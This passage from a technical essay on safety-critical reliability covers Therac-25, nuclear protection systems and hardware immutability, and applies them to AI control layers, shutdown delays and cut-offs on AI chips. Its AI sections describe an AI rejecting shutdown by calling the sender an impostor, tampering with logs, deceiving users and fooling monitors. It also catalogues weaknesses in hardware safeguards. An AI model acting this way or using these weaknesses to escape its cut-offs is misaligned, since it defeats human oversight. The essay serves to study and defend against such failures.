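|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 459 | 3 days |
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 32 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 | 320 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,515 | 8.8 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 88,000 years |

EDF and AREVA eventually planned 50,000 tests of the main protection system. One division would undergo 46,500 statistical tests, slightly more than the number required to support a claim of 10⁻⁴, and each of the other three would undergo 500. The remaining 2,000 would cover functions that not every division performs. An earlier plan had only 5,000 tests, which could support a claim of about 9 × 10⁻⁴. ONR was content with the larger programme but noted that statistical testing was still being researched.

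These numbers assume that no test fails. With one failure, reaching the same confidence in 10⁻⁴ takes about 66,000 tests instead of 46,050. If the developers then correct the fault, they have a new program, and a cautious assessor would restart the count from zero. The tests must also resemble real demands in kind and frequency, and the testers must be able to recognise a wrong response.

In the three-layer example, showing that the system's pfd is no worse than 5 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 921,000 demands without a control loss. Testing the layers separately would take 4,737 demands without a miss, of which 44 would show that the reviewer's pfd is no worse than 0.1, 90 that the monitor's is no worse than 0.05, and 4,603 that the cut-off's is no worse than 0.001. But these tests provide no evidence that the layers fail independently. Avoiding that assumption by testing the whole system takes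 about 916,000 more demands.

If a class 2 computer controlled the cut-off in the example, ONR's usual claim limit would raise the cut-off's claimed pfd from 0.001 to 0.01, and the system's pfd would rise tenfold to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### Can anyone demonstrate one failure in a billion?

Two papers from 1993 made the general case that testing cannot establish such small figures. Butler and Finelli considered life-critical software, such as aircraft controls, for which a typical target is 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. By the arithmetic above, demonstrating that with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours of testing, which is about 525,000 years on one test rig or 525 years on a thousand running in parallel.

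Butler and Finelli also considered two ways of avoiding so much testing. Reliability-growth models predict future failures from the rate at which developers have been finding and fixing faults, but these models also need excessive testing. Combining several programs does not avoid the testing either, since nobody can confirm by experiment that the programs fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who begins with almost no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000. On that basis, a good record justifies confidence about a future period of similar length, but not about one a million times longer.

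Assessors form an opinion before testing, based on how the developers worked, who checked the design and how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but they concluded that even combined with testing it fell far short of what ultra-high reliability requires. An assessor can reach 10⁻⁹ after a modest number of tests only if they were nearly convinced of it beforehand.

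Another reply is to wait for experience in service. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate 15 million hours annually. It would need about 300 years to reach 4.6 billion hours, with no relevant failures and no significant changes to the software. Passengers would also have to take the risk before this evidence was available.

Littlewood and Rushby's probability of imperfection may be the best of the replies because it avoids the need to estimate a tiny failure rate. But even engineers who are 99% sure that a program has no dangerous faults still have a 1% doubt, which is far greater than one in a billion.

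Some programs may well have a pfd below 10⁻⁹, or no faults at all, but it is difficult to know beforehand which ones.

### What British regulators ask for now

The international regulators' common position on licensing safety-critical software, published by ONR, holds that assessors must consider how developers specified, designed and wrote the program, as well as test results. British inspectors look for two separate lines of evidence. *Production excellence* means that the developers followed good practice throughout and made up for any lapses. *Independent confidence-building measures* are checks of the finished system by people other than the developers.

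For the UK EPR's main protection system, the independent checks included the statistical tests, a mathematical analysis of the program and a comparison of the original code with the code the machine would run. The mathematical analysis was not feasible for one module, which configured the system for its particular use, so the designers proposed to reverse-engineer what the module did and check that instead.

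The inspectors' guide in force during the dispute, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), had separate appendices on software reliability claims and on using different computer systems together. The current edition, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), is technically unchanged from the edition just before it and is due for review in December 2026.

In the newer small modular reactor design that Rolls-Royce SMR submitted for assessment, the simpler, hardwired system has a target pfd of 10⁻⁴ and the computer system has a target of 10⁻³. The UK EPR had the reverse, with 10⁻⁴ for its main computer and 10⁻³ for the system without one. ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024) found the Rolls-Royce targets achievable in principle, but noted that 10⁻³ is beyond what ONR initially expects of a class 2 computer system, so the company will need stronger evidence than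 usual. At least for class 2, then, designers can argue for a claim beyond ONR's initial limit.

The two Rolls-Royce targets multiply to 10⁻⁷, the same as the combined claim for Sizewell B. ONR states that multiplying them requires the two systems to be fully independent, including with respect to design faults. Rolls-Royce SMR plans to achieve this mainly by using different technologies from different manufacturers. Its early comparison of the two systems did not cover everything a safety function needs, and ONR asked the company to add sensors, the equipment that carries out the safety action, supporting services and, where relevant, human operators.

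Deliberate attack also threatens independence. ONR considers that the hardwired system greatly reduces the risk from cyber attack because it contains nothing programmable. But the company could not yet determine, using its method for assessing that risk, whether systems that fail independently by accident would also fail independently under attack. In a trial of the method, the assessors assumed that an attacker could affect only one of the computer system's three divisions, and ONR found no credible justification for this. Although accidental faults may affect one division at a time, an attacker who finds a weakness in one has good reason to try it on the others.

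## Therac-25, where software replaced hardware interlocks

The designers of the UK EPR eventually backed up their two computers with a system that had no software. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had instead relied mostly on software for the safety checks in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that went on sale in late 1982. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, which physically keep the beam off when something is out of place. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, using lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

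### Six overdoses

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X rays. For electrons, magnets spread the beam over a safe area. For X rays, the beam hit a target, and the resulting X rays passed through a flattener. The flattener absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the beam was at X-ray strength and the flattener wasn't in place, the patient could receive a huge dose. Software both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

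A typical treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The doses below are estimates.

| Date | Place | Dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | severe hip damage; died of cancer |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | unknown, probably lower | minor disability |
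| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | died of the overdose |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | up to 25,000 | died of the overdose |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | died of complications |

In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a coding error made the program miss most changes typed during that time. If the operator typed quickly enough, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

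Leveson and Turner report that in March 1986 the dose monitor, which could not measure a beam that strong, showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a low-priority pause. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators normally did, and the machine delivered a second burst as the patient was trying to get up.

The 1987 accident in Yakima had a different cause. During set-up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in a position meant only for using a light to line up the patient.

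### Checking the maker's figures

AECL had drawn a fault tree for the machine in March 1983. Its analysts left out remaining programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. They assumed the computer could go wrong only through faulty hardware or random disturbances such as alpha particles. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, but justified neither number.

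It makes little difference whether these are chances per treatment or per hour. Showing that a chance is as low as 4 × 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence would take more than a billion treatments or hours without a failure. AECL's quality manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that this meant 2,700 hours of use. Even without a failure, that many hours could show with the same confidence only that the rate was below about 1.7 × 10⁻³ an hour. The accidents also contradict the figure. If the eleven Therac-25s in service had given a million treatments, which is probably far too many, the two Tyler overdoses alone would put the chance of a wrong mode at about 500 times the fault tree's figure.

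AECL gave the second figure after the Hamilton accident. Its engineers suspected one of the switches that sensed the turntable's position, but they could not reproduce the fault and admitted they were not sure of the cause. They changed the switch design and the related software, then told hospitals in September 1985 that their analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

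Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, guesses that AECL took a typical failure probability for such a switch, 10⁻⁵, and multiplied it by the probabilities for the other interlocks. The result might be a fair estimate of how much less often the switch would cause an accident. But removing one cause can make a machine 100,000 times safer only if that cause accounted for at least 99.999% of the risk. If the switch had caused half the overdoses, a perfect repair would have made the machine only twice as safe.

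There had been two known overdoses in roughly the first two and a half years of use, or a little under one a year. With a 100,000-fold improvement, the expected wait for the next one would have been more than 100,000 years, but four more patients received overdoses within sixteen months.

The claim also made the next accident harder to recognise. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, the hospital's staff considered many causes and X-rayed the heating pad she slept with to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later explained that they had ruled out the machine partly because of the claimed five orders of magnitude. AECL also cited the figure when it argued that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury. When an accident would refute a very low risk figure, people who trust the figure will naturally look for another explanation.

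In September 1986, AECL claimed that its planned corrections improved safety by "many orders of magnitude". The second Yakima overdose came four months later, before hospitals had received those corrections. AECL's quality manager said they would have prevented it, which is plausible because the plan included a circuit that would shut off the beam without relying on software.

A later safety analysis used a very different figure, 10⁻⁴ failures an hour for any software event, which AECL based on the machine's history. If each of eleven machines ran for 2,000 hours a year, there would be about two failures a year. There were actually about 1.5 overdoses a year, so the figure is at least roughly the right size. But *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, objects that using one rate for every software error is like giving every possible fault in a car the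 same failure rate.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

The programmers had reused routines from the Therac-6 and Therac-20. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, AECL's analysts assumed the software had no design faults partly because those earlier machines had run for years without detectable errors.

The Therac-20 had the same fault that caused the Tyler overdoses. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found it after hearing about the accidents. Whenever new students began using the Therac-20 there, its fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. Borger found that the students edited treatment settings in unusual ways, which triggered the software fault. The machine's protective circuits then kept the beam off, so for years people mistook a dangerous software error for an occasional hardware nuisance.

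The software's good record therefore belonged partly to the interlocks. Suppose that software fails on a proportion s of treatments and an independent interlock misses a proportion h of those failures. Accidents then occur at a rate of s × h, and the chance of n treatments without one is (1 − sh)ⁿ. With h at 0.001 and 100,000 treatments, the results are:

| Software failure rate, s | Chance of no accident | Accidents expected without the interlock |
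|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 1,000 |

Any of the first three programs would probably have a clean record, even though one of them fails a hundred times as often as another. An analyst who credited the record to the software alone would be 99% confident that s was below 0.000046. The data support only an upper limit of 0.046, a thousand times higher, and calculating that limit requires knowing h.

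The three-layer example has the same problem. If the layers fail independently, the reviewer and the monitor together miss 50 of 10,000 harmful actions, and there is a 95% chance that the cut-off stops them all. If well-disguised actions tend to fool both, as in the earlier version, they miss about 230, but the chance that the cut-off stops them all is still 79%. An operator could hardly tell these cases apart by counting control losses, but could easily do so by counting how often the cut-off had to act. If the operator took a clean record as evidence that the cut-off was unnecessary and removed it, the system's pfd would rise from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.005, even with independent failures.

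Operators therefore need to log what each layer does on each demand. If the reviewer blocks an action before the monitor sees it, nobody learns whether the monitor would have caught it. It is better to have both judge every action separately and to log both verdicts, which shows how often they miss the same action. People saw the Chicago fuses blow, but for years nobody connected them with the software, so the log should also link each activation of the cut-off to the action that caused it.

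Such a log measures the first layers much better than the last. If only 50 demands reach the cut-off and it stops them all, that result supports a pfd of about 0.09, so showing 0.001 would still require separate tests. Harmful actions that every layer misses may not appear in the log, which is another reason to plant some.

AECL recorded very little. It told users in 1987 that the computer didn't have enough memory for an audit trail, and the Marietta clinic had turned off the printout of treatment data. Leveson and Turner recommend that every maker of dangerous equipment log hazards and investigate any hint of a problem. They describe a US Air Force programme in which contractors must also report failures in other systems with similar hardware. If a comparable rule had covered shared software, someone might have connected the Therac-20's blown fuses with the Therac-25.

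### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson and Turner write that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software itself. The same coding error that killed people in the Therac-25 blew fuses in another machine. Leveson reports that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, so it was reliable in the ordinary sense.

Leveson objects more broadly that accidents can result from how parts interact, even if every part works as its designers intended. In *Safeware*, Wears and Leveson make a similar point about health software, which can operate correctly and still produce a result that is wrong in its context. Adding up component failure rates would miss such accidents because no component has failed.

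The Therac-25 doesn't fit this objection well, because its program plainly contained errors. Leveson and Turner say that coding errors made the case unusual and that most computer-related accidents come from omissions in the requirements. American Airlines Flight 903 is a better example, because a monitor blanked the pilots' displays exactly as its designers had specified.

Leveson's alternative is the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a person, a program or a company's management, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller relies on a *process model*, its understanding of what the process is doing. Accidents happen when this loop fails to keep the process within safe limits, perhaps because feedback is missing or the process model is out of date.

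The matching method of analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, set out its four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for the wrong length of time.
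4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

One hazard of the Therac-25 is a beam at X-ray strength with no flattener in place. The "proceed" command is unsafe after an overdose, but a competent operator might still give it because the monitor shows an underdose and the machine often pauses for harmless reasons. One clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Separate tests of the monitor at ordinary doses and of the operator's typing would not reveal any of this.

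### STPA and loss of control over AI

Barrett and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in December 2025. They considered one simple loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and listed ways each part could go wrong. The people may be too slow, underestimate what the AI can do, or be unwilling to switch it off because their business depends on it. They may also relax safeguards after a period without accidents, mistaking good luck for evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary. An AI with its own goals could reject a shutdown command by treating the person who sent it as an impostor.

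They tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chats, and found it easy to apply. This is weak evidence that the method works, because they made up the case and did not compare STPA with other methods on it. They say the list may be incomplete and the approach may not extend to much more capable AI. They also left out systems with several interacting AI agents.

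The second study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), is closer to current practice. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues used public documents to model a typical AI company whose own engineers use a coding agent. The model already included monitoring, human review and restricted access. They applied STPA and two related methods.

The first related method is to check whether published plans assign every responsibility. This check found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents describe the power to pause or restrict a model but don't specify who holds it. They name someone who can expand a model's use early, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. The companies may have made these assignments privately.

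The next failure identified using STPA is a shutdown command that arrives after the agent has done harm. This can happen even if the monitor notices the problem and the switch works, because the warning waits in a queue or the company takes too long to decide. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of a 30-minute delay in reviewing its internal agents' work, which is a long time for software that can act within seconds.

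Analysts use the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how ordinary variations combine. The team that sets a company's policies influences its engineers, agent, code reviewers and monitors. Over several months, it may grant exceptions, delete alarms that have never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision can be reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. If all three pfds in the three-layer example doubled in this way, the system's pfd would rise eightfold to 4 × 10⁻⁵.

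FRAM assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, which seriously limits its use when the controlled process is an AI agent. A 2026 essay named after Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* emphasises this point. An AI system could act on any level of control above it by tampering with logs, deceiving its users or influencing regulators, and one breach could make the next easier.

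### What a fault tree can still do

Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees, which trace accidents to failed parts and a clear triggering event, because control may erode gradually. They also rejected numerical estimates because there is no agreed way to break loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case to count and no mature test of how often models attempt harmful actions. These are good reasons to distrust an overall probability of catastrophe, but weaker reasons to avoid all calculation.

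Once someone has thought of a late shutdown, an analyst can add it to the fault tree. Suppose that 2% of harmful actions do their damage before the cut-off can react. The cut-off's pfd becomes 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001), or about 0.021, and the system's pfd rises to 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, 21 times the original. No test of the switch alone would have revealed this. Unlike the STPA finding, the calculation also shows that halving the share of late shutdowns would lower the risk by almost half, while halving the switch's failure rate would lower it by only about 2%.

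STPA does not allow that comparison because it produces no probabilities or ranking. Carlucci and colleagues left both out because figures based on public documents would look better founded than they were. A company with their list still has to decide what to fix first and when the remaining risk is low enough. Other analysts might produce a different list from the same documents.

The fault tree in the Therac-25's later safety analysis was useful even though its figure for the software's failure rate, 10⁻⁴, was doubtful. The analysts argued that the tree still showed which single faults or combinations could cause an accident and which mattered most, and Leveson and Turner agreed. An outside consultant inspected the program and found no fault in the parts that controlled scanning and beam energy, but could not be confident in such complicated code. The analysis called for ten hardware changes,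 including interlocks to back up those two functions. The case for not relying on software alone did not depend on the 10⁻⁴ figure being exact.

That advice has not always lasted. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reports that many engineers still trust software enough to remove hardware protection.

Better records would help both approaches. Carlucci and colleagues want AI companies to track how much agent activity they monitor, how long they take to act on alerts, how many exceptions they have granted and whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. They suggest publishing summaries and giving auditors the full data confidentially. An analyst could use the time from alert to action to replace the invented 2% with a measured figure, and repeating the measurement after each new model would show whether the figure still held.

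## Hardware that was supposed to be unchangeable

Hardware interlocks protected patients in Chicago because the Therac-20's faulty software could not alter them. People trust a hardware cut-off on an AI system for the same reason. They rely on *immutability*, which means that nobody can change what a device does after its maker has built or locked it. To replace the invented 1% doubt in the three-layer example, an assessor has to look at what happened to other devices that people thought unchangeable.

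### Four ways to fix a function in place

Code that a factory builds into a chip has the strongest claim to being unchangeable, because changing it would mean making a new chip. When a phone starts, its processor runs this kind of code first, and the code determines which other programs the phone accepts.

One-time fuses are tiny links that a maker can set after manufacture, for example to store a cryptographic key. Each fuse can change only once, but an unused one can still change. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses, suggests using fuses for limited repairs to devices already sold. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prefers wiring the key permanently into the circuit, because someone could set the fuses wrongly, by accident or on purpose.

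A physical switch, often with a key, blocks changes in one position and allows them in another, so its protection depends on the people who hold the key. A one-way link carries data in only one direction, for instance with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. It protects equipment only if no other route exists. In 2026, AI developers discovered that some test environments they had thought were isolated were not.

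All four can fail, and routine tests find only some of the failures.

| Kind of failure | Example | Do routine tests find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | a relay seizes | yes, if the test uses that part |
| Design fault fixed in place | a mistake in start-up code | rarely |
| Wrong specification | the device checks the wrong thing | no |
| Alteration in supply or maintenance | somebody swaps a component | only if the tester looks for it |
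| Misuse | somebody leaves the key in the wrong position | only while it is there |

A wrong specification, like that of the monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, is especially hard to find. In cloud computing, a distant server uses *remote attestation* to prove to a customer that it is running genuine software in a protected part of its processor. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a widely used version of this procedure, which establishes that the software is genuine but not that the customer is connected to the right machine. A customer can therefore check a legitimate server and then send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented this.

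### Wear and the time between tests

A worn part in an idle safeguard gives no sign of trouble. If the operator tests the cut-off every January and one of its relays seizes in March, the cut-off would be broken for ten months without anyone knowing.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device is broken is about zero. After t hours it is about λt, and just before the next test it is about λT. The chance rises in a straight line, so the average is half the final value:

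average pfd = λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe this average as the mean share of time the safeguard is down. With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), it comes to 0.0044. That is more than four times the 0.001 in the three-layer example and would raise the system's pfd to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. To keep the contribution from wear down to 0.001, the operator would have to test every 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks.

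HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the formula to safeguards that face at most about one demand a year and take little time to repair compared with the interval between tests. Demands should also be much rarer than tests, or a real demand may expose the fault before a test does. In the three-layer example, with 100 demands a year, an average of about one every two years gets past the other layers and reaches the cut-off. The chance that such a demand arrives between one test and the next is 39% if tests are a year apart and 11% if they are twelve weeks apart.

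Tests also tend to leave out whatever is inconvenient to check. HSE gives the example of a valve with a dangerous failure rate of 0.016 a year, which the plant can test fully only when it shuts down every four years. The valve's average probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.032. A partial test every three months covers faults that account for 0.009 of that 0.016 and lowers the pfd to 0.015. Running the partial test every hour would still leave a pfd of 0.014, because the remaining faults go unchecked for four years. Similarly, an operator who tested the cut-off's signal every day but never disconnected the AI system would leave some faults unchecked.

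The λT/2 formula covers only faults that develop between tests. A design fault is present from the start and remains throughout, so changing the testing interval doesn't help.

### A key left in the programming position

Schneider Electric's Tricon is a controller that shuts down an industrial plant when conditions become dangerous. A physical key switch determines whether anyone can load a new program into it. In 2017, investigators found that attackers had put malware called Triton into Tricon controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to OT Security Notes (2026), Triton was the first known malware designed to attack safety systems.

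ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, lists the access the attackers needed. They had to reach the network reserved for safety equipment, and the key had to be in the "PROGRAM" position, where somebody had left it. The attack still failed, because the safety system shut the plant down safely. A controller that responds to an internal fault by stopping the plant is much safer than one that carries on without protection.

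This kind of lock is difficult to put into a calculation because the chance that it fails depends on how long an attacker can wait. If staff leave the key in the programming position in 2% of weeks, and the weeks are independent, an attacker who is already in the network has a 65% chance of at least one opportunity in a year. An assessor who entered 2% as the chance that somebody can alter the controller would be right only for a single attempt in a random week.

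ICS-CERT advises plants to keep the controllers in locked cabinets and to display an alarm whenever the key is in the programming position. The alarm should shorten each opportunity for attack. But Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* (2020) reported defects in the controller's communication module that attackers could exploit even with the key in the "Run" position, to interrupt service or prepare a later attack.

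### Faults that nobody can repair

Fixed start-up code doesn't contain a key that someone could expose, so its failures come from mistakes made before it left the factory. In 2018, researchers disclosed such a mistake in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported that the code accepts small corrections only in the factory, so every console already sold would keep the fault.

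A year later, a researcher published a fault in the start-up code of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, of the CERT Coordination Center, wrote that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity. But the damage was limited because an attacker had to have the phone in hand, restarting the phone undid the attacker's changes, and the fault did not by itself expose data that the phone's separate security chip protected. In June 2026, researchers disclosed a different unrepairable fault in the next two generations, the A12 and A13. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, the A14 and later chips appear to be safe from it.

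Intel and AMD server processors have *confidential computing* features, which are meant to keep a customer's data private while it is being processed, even from the cloud company that runs the server. Researchers have broken these features several times since 2025.

| Protection | Failure made public | Access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code, Nvidia Tegra X1 | 2018 | physical | newly made chips only |
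| Start-up code, Apple A5–A11 | 2019 | physical | replace the device |
| Encrypted memory, Intel and AMD servers | October 2025 | physical | none planned |
| Isolation of customers' software, AMD servers | January 2026 | administrator | update |
| Isolation of customers' software, AMD servers | April 2026 | administrator | update |
| Start-up code, Apple A12 and A13 | June 2026 | physical | replace the device |

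Another failure followed in September 2026. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack affects up-to-date Intel and AMD processors. An attacker needs control of the server's software, brief access to the machine and a device that costs less than $200 to build. This was partly a failure of specification, because the designers had left out a guarantee that data in memory is current so that the protection could cover the large memory of a cloud server.

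In the table, the faults in fixed code required physical access to the device, and nobody could repair them. The two AMD faults that required only an administrator's privileges were in parts that AMD could update. The first repairs for the fault described in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* came out in mid-2025, about six months before AMD published the fault. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists repairs for the other fault, dated from November 2025 to April 2026.

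An AI agent may well have administrator privileges on the machine it runs on, but it would need a person's help to open a server. This gives fixed hardware an advantage against an AI system, at least while the people with physical access are trustworthy. But a mistake in fixed hardware lasts as long as the device. According to MITRE's *TID-220*, designers make the foundation of a device's security unchangeable so that attackers can't undermine it, but this also prevents the owner from correcting faulty code or replacing a stolen key. In one line of Siemens industrial controllers, every device held the same secret material, so an attacker could use the security chip from one to produce altered software that the others would accept.

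Whether a device has failed also depends on what its maker promised. After the October 2025 research, AMD announced no repair in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because the product is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD did repair a different physical weakness, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, that it also considered out of scope. But anyone who uses these processors to restrain their owners is relying on resistance to physical attacks, which the makers never promised. SC Media reports that the 2025 failure could also compromise Nvidia's equivalent protection for AI chips.

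This list of failures makes hardware look worse than it is, because devices that hold up don't make the news. Unpublished faults make hardware look better than it is. In July 2026, Magnet Forensics sued the firm that had disclosed the A12 and A13 fault. MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026) reports the allegation that it was substantially the same fault a former employee had worked on at Magnet. If so, some people knew the chips were alterable before the public did.

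### Turning a record into a doubt

Suppose that n comparable devices have been in use for long enough to judge, and people have found k of them alterable. The simplest way to estimate the doubt about the next device is to start by treating every possible share of alterable devices, from none to all, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After the record has updated it, the probability that the next device is alterable is

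(k + 1)/(n + 2)

With no record, this gives 1/2. Ten predecessors without a failure give 1/12, or about 8.3%. Reaching 1% takes 98 predecessors without a failure, or 198 if one failed. In the calculation from the Sizewell B section, a doubt of 8.3% instead of 1% would raise the three-layer system's pfd to 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, 84 times the original figure.

One objection is that nobody starts with even odds that a simple relay is alterable. The Jeffreys prior instead gives more weight to nearly all devices being sound or nearly all being flawed. With that prior, ten clean predecessors leave a doubt of 4.5%, and it takes 49 to reach 1%. The choice of prior therefore changes the answer by about a factor of two here, which is small compared with the effect of choosing which devices are comparable.

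In August 2019, an analyst who knew of no fault in the start-up code of seven generations of Apple chips, the A5 to the A11, would have put the probability that the next one had a fault at 1/9, or 11%. A month later, after one researcher's disclosure, the analyst would have used the same formula to get 8/9, or 89%. Neither figure is right, because the seven generations shared a single fault and were hardly seven separate trials. An analyst who counted them as one design would have gone from 33% to 67%. The A12, which was already on sale, turned out to be faulty.

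The Tricon shows how much an estimate for a single product can depend on which past cases it uses. Schneider Electric's *Tricon* advertises more than a billion hours of operation with no failure on demand. If each controller faced one demand a year, that would be about 114,000 successes, enough for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 4 × 10⁻⁵. The controller's certificate supports only a pfd between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. But nearly all the demands in the operating record were accidental. An estimate of whether capable attackers with access to the safety network could alter a controller should use earlier attacks of that kind. In Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, the company's staff said they knew of only one victim, and there the attackers did get their software into the controller. One failure in one trial gives a doubt of 2/3.

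That estimate is very crude, but it measures what matters for immutability. A billion hours without a failure is strong evidence that hardware resists wear, but almost no evidence that it resists a skilled attacker. For an AI system, the comparison changes with each new model. If older models tried to alter a cut-off and failed, that is good evidence about those models, but it may not apply to newer ones. The skill an attacker needs can also fall, as when the researchers behind the September 2026 failure said they were releasing their designs and code.

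A device's age matters because faults take time to come to light. Apple began selling the A5 in 2011 and the A12 in 2018, and in both cases about eight years passed before anyone published the fault. Suppose that faults in alterable devices become public at a steady rate, after eight years on average, and that the doubt about a new device starts at 50%. If nobody has reported a fault after two years, the doubt is still 44%. After eight years it is 27%, and after twenty years it is 8%. Two cases are too few to establish the rate, but ten clean predecessors that all went on sale last year deserve much less weight than the formula gives them. By the time a device is old enough to trust, its parts may be wearing out and attackers may have better tools.

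### What proof and inspection can add

Few safeguards will ever have 98 comparable predecessors, so most of the reduction in doubt has to come from examining the device itself. A computer-checked proof covers every input, not just the tested ones, but it addresses only one of the five kinds of failure, design faults. If half of an 8.3% doubt concerns design faults and a proof removes nine-tenths of that half, the doubt falls only to 4.6%.

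A proof that the server's software is genuine would not have revealed the remote-attestation fault. The standards group responsible for the procedure is now adding formal verification to its work, which should help if the mathematicians also specify the right requirement about location.

Inspection covers more kinds of failure but less thoroughly. If an expert review has a 70% chance of finding an existing flaw and finds none, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a flaw from 8.3% to 2.7%. Lowering it to 1% would take a review with an 89% chance of finding the flaw. A second 70% review would also be enough if the two reviews missed flaws independently, but people who check each other's work often miss the same things.

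A review that finds flaws is harder to interpret, because repairing them makes the product safer but finding several suggests that there are more. Google examined version 1.5 of the software module at the centre of Intel's protection for virtual machines and found several new vulnerabilities. Intel (2026) released updates in February for faults in such modules, some of which could have let an attacker gain extra privileges. If hardware cannot be changed, the owner can respond to flaws found after manufacture only by replacing it.

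Petrie proposes checking for alterations made in the supply chain by taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. If somebody has altered 10,000 chips in a production run of a million, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 are altered, the chance is 3%. The method therefore works far better against the threat Petrie has in mind, unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips, than for an operator who depends on one particular cut-off. The inspectors must also be able to recognise an alteration. If the attacker changed the design before manufacture, every chip will look the same, and only a comparison with an unaltered copy of the design would reveal the change.

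### Hardware safeguards for AI chips

Most proposals to put safeguards into AI chips are meant to control the chips' owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 such mechanisms by whether they monitor what chips are doing, verify claims about it, or enforce a rule. Only the enforcing kind could serve as a cut-off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one example, offline licensing. A licence unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another.

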